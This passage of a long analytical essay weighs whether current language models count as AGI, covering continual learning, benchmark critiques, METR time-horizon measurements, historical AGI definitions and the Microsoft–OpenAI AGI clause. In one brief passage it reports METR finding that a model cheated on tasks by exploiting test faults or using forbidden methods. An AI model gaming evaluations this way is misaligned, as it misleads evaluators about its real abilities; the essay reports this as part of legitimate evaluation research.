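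Greenblatt also denied that human learning is different in kind from what developers already do. He suggested that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting a little, and that a developer could train a model on the same signals. Patel had said that such training would need a specially built set of exercises for every part of an editor's job. Greenblatt thought that simple further training would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy product. He said the models' real disadvantages were that they were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt. Both are differences of degree, but a large enough difference still matters to an employer, who would not keep an editor who needed ten thousand corrections before she stopped cutting the best joke.

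The practical claim is most convincing for knowledge that exists only in one workplace. A developer can teach a model tax law before release and make each new version better at it, but can't teach it in advance that one client always sends the wrong receipts in March, or that the finance director says "fine" when she means no. An accountant's assistant needs hundreds of such facts, and many of them, like the editor's unstated preferences, would never get into a notes file.

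## Doubts about test scores and about the term AGI

Patel and his critics could settle most of their disagreement by watching an assistant work for a few months. Some people think watching it work could never show whether it was intelligent. Others think "generally intelligent" is a poor description of anything, including people.

### Right answers from a different process

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply that *Nature* published, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing good benchmark scores with general intelligence. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks that leaves out most of the mess of real situations, such as shifting goals or unfamiliar events. General intelligence is supposed to show in how a system handles that mess. Like Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, they worry that developers tune models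 to the tests. In medical tests that the three cite, models still answered accurately when key information was missing, probably because they had seen the questions before, but became unreliable after minor changes to the questions.

They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weaker evidence because it is a forecast, and because a firm can also fail to make money from intelligent employees.

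Their deeper objection is that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964 the psychologists Herrnstein and Loveland reported training pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this doesn't show that a pigeon can form abstractions or reason flexibly, and that humanlike answers don't show that a model can either.

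The example proves less than they need. We doubt that a pigeon knows what a person is, mainly because it can't do anything else with the idea. It can't tell you that the woman in the photograph had grandparents, or that she would mind if you took her hat. An LLM can produce these further behaviours, so the comparison with pigeons weakens as the range of tasks widens, and Chen and colleagues rely on that range.

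A 2025 study by Quattrociocchi, Loru and others gives a better example. People and models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdicts, but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people often lowered their confidence or refused to commit. The models tended to give confident ratings anyway, even when the material plainly stated that the evidence was uncertain. The researchers call this "epistemia", meaning that plausible text takes the place of weighing evidence.

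Anybody who uses a model to check a news site should know about this defect. But the researchers found it by looking at what people and models did, so their study is an argument against trusting the final ratings alone, and hardly one against judging by behaviour. Different criteria matter when they lead to different answers, and testers can deliberately create cases where they do, even if the criteria agree the rest of the time.

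### Imitation gold

The philosopher Edward Feser would not be satisfied by any number of tests like the one with the swapped bottles. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, compares Chen and colleagues to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then claims to have found some. Pyrite also fits that definition, so the miner can't use it to prove he has gold, even if he does. Feser thinks defining intelligence as doing many cognitive tasks has the same fault, because a good imitation would satisfy the definition. He holds that intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He regards skill at mathematics or science as a result of intelligence, not as intelligence itself.

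Yet people told gold from pyrite for centuries before anybody knew what was inside an atom. For example, they hit the sample with a hammer, since gold flattens and pyrite shatters. They needed better tests, but they could find them without knowing the essence of gold. Feser could reply that they were lucky, because nature had not made a perfect imitation. That is true, but our tests of people have the same limit. Nobody has seen a colleague form an abstract concept. We credit her with concepts because of what she says and does, and Chen and colleagues ask us to judge machines the same way.

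Feser answers that we already know how machines produce their output. He compares them to stage magicians such as Penn and Teller, who may fool everyone in the theatre. Nobody needs to weigh the evidence that their magic is real, because they use sleight of hand, which could never produce real magic. A computer, he says, responds only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so it can only simulate thought, however good its output becomes.

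The comparison fails because the magician doesn't really saw the woman in half, while a machine that "only simulates" proving a theorem still produces a proof that mathematicians can check and use. A book also contains proofs without understanding them, but it can't write a new one on request. A reader commenting on the post argued similarly that a machine that could do any human job would change the world whether or not we called its thinking real. Another asked whether there was any task that Feser would say no computer could ever do. A supporter replied that no performance, however impressive, would amount to thinking. If that is the view, even a machine that did everything HAL does wouldn't count as evidence against it, and the view can't help us find out how far AI has come.

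The first reader also asked how people learn what words mean, given that they have only sounds, gestures and other physical things to go on. Neurons, like computer chips, respond to the physical properties of signals. The argument about symbols therefore seems to show that brains don't understand anything either, unless the human intellect is more than physical. Feser believes that it is, so he can accept his own argument. A reader who doesn't share that belief needs another reason to treat neurons and chips differently.

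Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, gives an argument that doesn't depend on an immaterial intellect. We don't fully know how the human mind produces behaviour, so intelligence is the only explanation we have for what people do. We have another explanation for an LLM's behaviour, because engineers built it to predict tokens, and Vannacci thinks this accounts for what it does. He would accept a claim of AGI only if evidence showed that the known mechanism could not fully explain the system's behaviour.

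No computer could meet that condition, since every computer does what its mechanism makes it do. By the same standard, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. Token prediction explains why a model produces text, but not why the text contains the correct diagnosis. Something in the weights must account for that, and "understanding" may or may not be a good name for it. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* claim to functionalism, roughly the view that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Philosophers have argued about functionalism for decades, and higher test scores won't settle the dispute.

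### How long a task a model can finish

Other parts of the reply are easier to check. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that LLMs lack persistent goals, struggle with long-horizon reasoning and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their work. The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred software tasks and measures the length of each by how long a human expert takes. A model should succeed half the time on tasks as long as its 50% time horizon, and four times out of five on tasks as long as its 80% horizon. Because these lengths refer to human time, a model may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

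The method amounts to fitting a curve of this form to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In spring 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about 3 hours. The novelist and technology investor Ramez Naam gives the 80% horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and says the best models managed only a few seconds in early 2020. So the claim that models struggle with long tasks was already out of date in one sense, because completing half of a set of two-day programming jobs is a lot.

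The gap between the two horizons is just as informative, because it lets us estimate how often the model succeeds on shorter tasks. If h is 16 hours and the model succeeds 80% of the time at 4 hours, then b is 1, and the model should succeed on 94% of one-hour tasks and 98.5% of quarter-hour tasks. An assistant that does thirty quarter-hour jobs a week would then get one wrong about every two weeks, usually without detecting the error. Many offices would accept that error rate, but it would be too high for a system like HAL, which runs a spacecraft with people aboard.

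*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect LLMs to struggle with long tasks. Its co-authors include LeCun, who has long argued that errors build up as an LLM writes. If the chance of a mistake at each step is e, the chance of completing n steps without one is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, a model completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. It also sets no permanent limit, because halving e roughly doubles the number of steps the model can manage, and something like this seems to have happened several times.

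The measurements have problems of their own. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Its results were also becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, as few tasks remained that models couldn't do. In June METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how one counted the model's cheating. Cheating here meant exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. Critics who had worried that developers were training models for the test could now add that a model may cheat while taking it.

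On 20 November METR published longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But the models did much worse on tasks whose answers could not be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

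Records of real work suggest the same thing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the completion rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That is fast progress, but a model that really had a 50% horizon of forty hours and the same curve as above would complete over 90% of three-hour tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

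Naam estimates from such records that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and broken tools, so it is more generous than the company's own. Part of the gap arises because benchmark tasks have to be tidy enough to mark. Another part arises because METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and Naam says that an expert in the particular area might be up to ten times faster. If he is right, a ten-hour task on METR's scale could take one hour for the person who normally does it. Some of the gap would then be due to what that person has learned on the job, which is the advantage that Patel thought a fixed model could never match.

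Quattrociocchi and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about long tasks, but they still seem right about judgement and human correction. It would be more accurate to claim that models struggle with long tasks whose success is hard to check.

### Great ability beside odd mistakes

In a 141-hour test in the computer game Minecraft, Astra got further than any AI before it. Then a monster blew up the chest that held its best equipment, and Astra spent the next several hours doing almost nothing but farming potatoes, as Tom's Hardware reported in *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. The testers wrote that the model "appeared defeated", though they could observe only the farming. Both enthusiasts and sceptics could find support in such a run, depending on whether they cite the first hundred hours or the rest.

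Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think both would be making the same mistake of imagining a single scale with mice low down, people in the middle and superintelligence at the top. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments, but there are many of each and no correct way to weight them. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible formula would give it a very different score. The two averages that put GPT-5 at 58 or at 24 are an example.

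Even the ranking of models depends on how benchmarks are weighted. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Astra scores 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and the pattern in AI "strange intelligence". Researchers have long known that tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image-recognition program give it an absurd label. Marcus treated such mistakes as a sign that the programs had learned only something superficial. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that the programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. They also point out that people fall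 for optical illusions. You can measure two lines, find them equal, and still see one as longer, but nobody concludes that you lack general intelligence.

This is a good reply to anyone who tries to refute a claim of AGI by pointing to one silly answer. Walsh bet that Astra would fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old, and he will probably win. Such a failure would show that Astra has not matched every human ability, but on this view it would not show that Astra lacks general intelligence. Equally, enthusiasts can't infer wide ability from a machine's high IQ score.

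Under the definition, each kind of task a system can't do narrows its range, so a defender of AI can't consistently dismiss every failure as one more blind spot. Some gaps also narrow the range much more than others. Mistaking a strawberry for a poodle affects only a few pictures, but a system that can't retain what it learns while working has trouble wherever the important facts emerge after the work has begun, as they do in most jobs and on every long voyage.

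If AI is strange, most famous fictional machines are also a poor guide to it, because writers gave them roughly human minds. Someone expecting an android like Data from *Star Trek* could fail to recognise an AI with a very different mind. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) uses a different fictional example, Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which scientists study an ocean that seems intelligent and never work out how its mind is organised.

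### Whether people are general

Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop the term AGI because they think even people don't have general intelligence. They argue that evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, such as walking and recognising things, and that we seem general to ourselves only because we can't perceive the abilities we lack. For example, they say the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is brilliant only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him.

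The chess example shows that people are not the best at everything, but they could still be general. A family doctor is a general practitioner even though she is worse than a surgeon at surgery and worse than a pharmacist at remembering doses. The word "general" nearly always has a range that everyone understands.

When LeCun made a similar argument in December 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that he was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Musk agreed with Hassabis. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis made a weaker claim about the brain, that it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data, like the idealised computer called a Turing machine. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so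 they can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither side's standard seems right. Hassabis's condition is too easy to meet, because a cheap laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. Nearly all the possible problems Goldfeder and colleagues have in mind are patternless, like memorising a billion random pairs of numbers, and failing at those is no great limitation. The ordinary meaning of "general" lies somewhere between the two standards, and its boundary is vague.

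Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the term AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. They expect such systems to specialise, and say that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem. The theorem counts against a machine that is best at literally everything, but much less against one that is good at most things people care about. Those things have a lot of structure in common, and a single LLM already does olympiad problems and tax questions. The proposal allows for such a broad system, since it can contain specialised parts.

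They also require that a definition give researchers something to measure. They choose the speed at which a system learns new tasks, which they prefer to an endless checklist of skills. But measuring that speed still requires a list of tasks to try, and they leave open what makes a task useful or important.

Their choice also means that the dispute over learning would continue without the word AGI. Brockman and Huang would have to show how fast Astra learns to do what it can't yet do, which is close to what Chollet asked for in 2019. They would have some evidence, since Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra took on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. That figure seems to come from the more helpful harness, and the organisers warn that closed games with fixed rules don't capture the open-ended complexity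 of the real world. Still, the result is impressive by the standard of speed.

But playing the game doesn't change Astra's weights. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure how long a system takes to acquire a skill, but they don't specify whether it has acquired the skill when it first plays the game well or only when it can still play well the next day without its notes.

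## Has the meaning of AGI been changed?

Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the term AGI, but most people in the dispute still use it, and each side accuses the other of changing its meaning. Enthusiasts say that sceptics add a new requirement whenever a machine meets the last one, most recently lasting memory. Sceptics say that companies have loosened the definition to fit their products. We can check both accusations against what people wrote before these systems existed.

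### Six definitions

Mark Gubrud, the first person known to have used the term, worried in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that armies and factories able to run without people would set off a new arms race. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain that could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and take over from a human mind at almost any stage of "industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or modelled on the brain, as long as they could replace human brains in work such as running a mine, flying a plane or planning a battle.

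Gubrud's systems had to acquire knowledge, but he didn't say whether they had to keep acquiring it once they were at work. He noted that a factory could copy such a machine "without a 20-year educational process", so the copies, at least, would start work already educated. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, quotes his definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound broader than it was.

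Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. He suggested it to Ben Goertzel as the title for a book, which Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. They described AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts. The systems must also learn to deal with problems they "didn't know about at the time of their creation". This is the clearest early statement that an AGI has to keep learning after its makers have finished building it. The definition is also fairly undemanding about performance, because it includes no comparison with human beings.

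In the same year, Legg and Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition of intelligence in general. Their informal version, which the essay *agi (disambiguation)* quotes in its history of the term, is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. An environment might be a maze, a card game or a stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale that stops at 1. K(μ), which Chollet writes as H, is the length in bits of the environment's shortest program. An environment with a 3-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. Simple environments count most, but the agent gains a little from every other one it can handle.

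Like Chollet's measure, this score is an ideal that nobody can calculate exactly. It also has no threshold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which uses the score to discuss how AI might progress beyond human level, treats this as an advantage because intelligence then forms a continuum. To define "AGI", it instead uses median human performance at most cognitive tasks.

Legg and Hutter's agent can't do well without learning. Nobody tells it which environment it is in, so it has to find out from what it observes and which actions earn a reward. But the agent, π, is a fixed rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. The rule stays the same as the history grows, much as an LLM's weights stay the same as its context window fills up. So this definition requires learning on the job, but it doesn't require a change in the part of the system that corresponds to the weights.

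The OpenAI Charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that doesn't mention learning. A system might need to learn to outperform people, but one that could do so without learning would still qualify.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a Google DeepMind group that included Legg, compared nine earlier definitions and replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. "Emerging AGI" equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent AGI" reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and the next two levels begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles. The group thought Competent AGI best matched many existing definitions, but placed the definition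 in OpenAI's Charter two levels higher, at the 99th percentile.

Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. Yet they rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as an Emerging AGI, their lowest level of AGI, although its weights did not change while people used it. Learning inside the context window must therefore have been enough for that level. They don't say whether a system at a higher level would have to remember what it learned.

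Burnell and colleagues include learning and memory in their list of ten mental faculties, and propose to compare AI systems on each one with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They observe in a footnote that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and say that for truly robust behaviour systems should be able to learn and retain new knowledge and skills over time. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, regardless of how its memory works, so a good notes file might count. But they also name learning among the faculties that still lack good tests, so nobody can yet properly check whether a system meets this part of the framework.

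| Definition | Level of performance | Learning after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Rivals the human brain, and can replace it in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations | Implied, since the system must acquire knowledge, but he doesn't say when |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | Solves a variety of complex problems, with no comparison to people | Required |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | A score with no threshold | Implied, since the agent must work out each new environment |
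| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Absent |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | For Competent AGI, the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Required, but they don't mention retention |
| Burnell and colleagues, 2026 | A profile across ten faculties, with no single pass mark | Required, and systems should also retain what they learn |

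### What these definitions imply about current models

Whether a model is an AGI depends heavily on which definition in the table one uses. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passes on definitions based purely on performance, but fails on the ladder of Morris and colleagues, the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns. On economic definitions like the Charter's, the result is undecided without evidence that AI is replacing labour.

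Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so his verdicts are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. But they support his more general point that better models alone won't end the disagreement, because the definitions are based on different kinds of achievement.

GPT-6 Astra probably satisfies the 2007 description of AGI. It can solve a great variety of complex problems, and in ARC-AGI-3 it worked out the rules of games it had never seen. Nobody knows whether it has a reasonable degree of self-understanding, but "reasonable" is a loose requirement. It does much worse by Gubrud's definition, which requires a system that can replace human brains in essentially any phase of industry. The definition in OpenAI's Charter is also hard to meet. By the company's own estimate, its agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks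 that take a person between two and eight hours. Research at OpenAI is only a small part of the world's economically valuable work, but it is the part that the company knows best and has the most reason to automate. Brockman could therefore defend the phrase "the AGI era" more easily with the 2007 book than with the Charter.

### Tests that people set in advance

People can argue about whether a system meets a definition, so some have proposed concrete tests instead. Machines have clearly passed the oldest of these, the Turing test, as GPT-4.5 did in Jones and Bergen's study when given a persona. Turing did not require a machine to fool a panel of specialists for a whole day, and nobody has shown that an LLM could.

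Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the robot Shakey, proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to replace Turing's test. He wrote that AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and that the fraction of those jobs a machine could do acceptably would measure progress. The test is strict because each job includes many tasks. If every job had ten tasks and a model could do nine of them, it could do 90% of the tasks but none of the jobs. Nobody has a reliable figure for Nilsson's fraction in 2026. It must be well below 1, since many jobs involve manual work, and Patel's experience suggests that even an editing job may include tasks a model can't do, such as learning what the boss likes.

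Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to go into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, recognise an unfamiliar coffee maker and guess which cupboard the mugs are in. Astra can't take this test by itself because it has no body. LeCun said in November that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training, which suggests that a robot would fail too. This is a sceptic's opinion rather than a trial result, so the test is probably unmet, but not certainly. Many definitions of AGI would not require passing it. Morris and colleagues say that physical skill adds to a system's generality but don't make it a condition of AGI.

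Morris and colleagues list five tasks that Gary Marcus proposed for machines in 2022: understanding a film, understanding a novel, working as a competent cook in any kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form. The cook faces the same obstacles as Wozniak's coffee maker. The program may be closer, since models can now finish long software tasks, but "without bugs" is a high standard when OpenAI's agents still produce work that looks finished and isn't. Whether a model understands a novel depends on what the examiner asks. Morris and colleagues say that failing some of these tasks may show that a system isn't an AGI, but they doubt that passing them all would show that it is.

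Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test that leaves less to the examiner's judgment. The AI receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues like the emphasis on long, complicated work in the real world, but worry about letting a machine act with profit as its only goal. Astra's run in Minecraft lasted less than six days, so it probably couldn't run a business for months.

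AI has passed only one of these tests without dispute, and many people responded by deciding that the test didn't matter much.

### The AI effect

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news. People in the field call the tendency to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI, described a chorus of critics who met each new success by saying that it wasn't really thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave the best-known version, usually quoted as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who made Tesler's remark famous, has argued that we redraw the borders of real intelligence to keep humanity special, reclassifying an ability as mechanical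 when a machine takes it over.

Some people surely do this. But people can also stop trusting a test because they learned something about it from the result, and chess is the clearest example. For decades, people treated chess as a stand-in for thinking. Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with the game and want to talk about poetry. When Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it could do nothing but play chess. It had won largely by searching through an enormous number of positions. Chess had seemed a good test because the only good players anyone had met were people, who can do many other things, but Deep Blue showed that a machine could play well without those other abilities.

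So those who lost interest in chess after 1997 weren't necessarily protecting human pride. They could name things that Deep Blue couldn't do but that nearly everyone had expected of a chess champion. A critic who is merely avoiding a conclusion can't name any such failure. He might say that a machine would be intelligent if it could play chess, write a good essay and diagnose an illness. When a single system does all three, and everything else he expected of it, he says these abilities were only ever statistics. He has changed his mind about what passing the test shows without learning anything new about the test.

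Morris and colleagues use both kinds of reasoning about the Turing test. They write that modern LLMs pass some versions of the test and that it is therefore clearly not a sufficient criterion for AGI. That argument works only if we already know that LLMs aren't AGI, so an enthusiast could fairly call it moving the goalposts. But they also say that the test often shows how easy people are to fool, and they cite the 1966 work on ELIZA. This is a much better reason, and it was available half a century before any LLM existed.

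The demand for lasting learning resembles the reassessment of chess more than the evasion. Hardly anyone expected a machine that could win olympiad medals but couldn't remember a colleague's name the next morning, because in people the two abilities nearly always occur together. When machines showed one without the other, critics learned that the medals were weaker evidence than they had thought. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI "continually shift" as machines master new tasks. They tried to stop this by listing in advance all ten abilities they require, which makes any later addition easy to notice.

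### When the definition was worth money

For almost seven years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI also depended on the meaning of AGI. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay its costs. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it for as long as possible.

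The Charter's definition was too vague for such an agreement. Willison quotes a December 2024 report in The Information that the two companies had agreed on a financial definition the year before. Under it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. An accountant could apply this standard, but it has little to do with intelligence. Whether a system met it could depend on whether OpenAI used it to sell advertising or gave it away to schools.

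METR's *AGI*, an overview of definitions, mentions 10% annual growth in the world economy as another economic standard. The standard comes from a remark Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made in February 2025. Few economies have ever grown that fast, and Microsoft stood to benefit from a standard that was hard to meet, though Nadella may still have believed it was the right one.

The companies changed the procedure on 28 October 2025. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until AGI or 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to the models and products, which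 were its most valuable asset, now ran until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived.

In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft announced that its licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about progress to mean the clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

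Brockman was therefore right in September when he said that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. If he had declared AGI under the previous autumn's terms, the panel would have had to meet, and if it had agreed with him, OpenAI could have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. By September 2026 a declaration would have had neither effect, so nobody can reasonably accuse him of welcoming the AGI era to escape the contract. But the panel was the only body with a duty to examine such a claim and reach a verdict, and once it was gone, OpenAI could talk about AGI without having to satisfy anybody.

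OpenAI still has other reasons to use the word. Aguilera Briones points out that its chief executive has questioned whether the term is useful while the company keeps raising money on the promise of building AGI. Critics have a stake too, since someone who has spent years predicting that LLMs would fail has a reputation to protect. The first week of September fairly closely matched the prediction in *agi (disambiguation)*, written while the clause was still in force, that some company would eventually declare AGI, everyone would argue about it on Twitter, and the outside world would look "basically the same as the day before".

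### Which way the meaning has moved

The sceptics' accusation is largely true of OpenAI. Altman has described AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields", a definition that *agi (disambiguation)* criticises as particularly weak. It replaces the Charter's "outperform" with "at human level" and its "most" with "many". According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Altman also said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. He may well be right, but this view makes the claim that AGI has arrived harder to test.

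Outside OpenAI, the required level of performance has moved in both directions. METR reserves the term AGI for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last months, which is much more than Morris and colleagues required for Competent AGI. Google DeepMind's standard became stricter in one way and looser in another. In 2023 a Competent AGI had to do well on most cognitive tasks, whereas the 2026 framework treats a serious weakness in any one of ten faculties as a failure to match human generality. But the 2023 standard compared AI on each task with adults who had the relevant skill, while the 2026 framework compares it with a cross-section of adults who finished school. For example, a model that prepares tax returns would previously have had to keep up with people who know how to prepare them, but would now have to keep up with a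 group that includes many people who don't.

*agi (disambiguation)* argues that definitions of AGI have gradually become more measurable and more achievable. They do seem to have become more measurable, but it is doubtful that they have generally become more achievable, because the description in the 2007 book was already modest. Only some of the people who used the term in the past meant a machine that could do everything a person can.

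Enthusiasts are mostly wrong to say that sceptics added learning to the definition of AGI once models could do everything else. Goertzel and Pennachin required learning in 2007. In 2015 the roboticist Murray Shanahan described AGI as AI that isn't specialised but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". His is one of the nine definitions that Morris and colleagues examined. The Charter is the exception, because it leaves learning out. A company that relies on the Charter can therefore ignore whether its models learn, but it would be wrong to claim that its critics invented the requirement.

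The enthusiasts have a stronger case about retention, which none of the first five definitions in the table mentions. It became explicit only with Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025 and Burnell and colleagues in 2026, after LLMs had made its absence obvious. But the earlier writers may have left it out because they took it for granted. Shakey stored the plans it learned, and a program that learned to play a game could normally still play it the next day. If so, the sceptics have only spelled out something the definition already assumed.

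*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) finds that none of the definitions based on the ability to learn specify what learning is, so it remains unclear whether prompting a model with examples in its context window counts. The definitions from 1997 and 2007 can't settle this, because they predate machines that could master a task and need to be taught it again hours later.

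## Does learning within the context window count?

The old definitions don't settle whether a model that picks up a task inside its context window has learned it, but we can look at how the model does this and how far it gets. Suppose a user types 1→3, 2→5, 3→7 and then "10→". A current LLM will continue with 21, following the rule of doubling the number and adding one, though nobody has stated the rule and the model's weights haven't changed. If the user opens a new session and types only "10→", the model no longer has the examples, so 21 is no better supported than any other number.

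### How examples change the answer

An LLM represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to later ones. The network uses its weights to compute three more lists for every token, known as the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the results into shares aᵢ that add up to 1, and mixes the values vᵢ in those proportions:

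information added = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The better a token's key matches the query, the more its value counts. The weights that produce the queries, keys and values stay fixed, but how much each value counts depends on what is in the window. The same weights that lead to 21 here would therefore lead to 100 if the user had typed 1→1, 2→4, 3→9.

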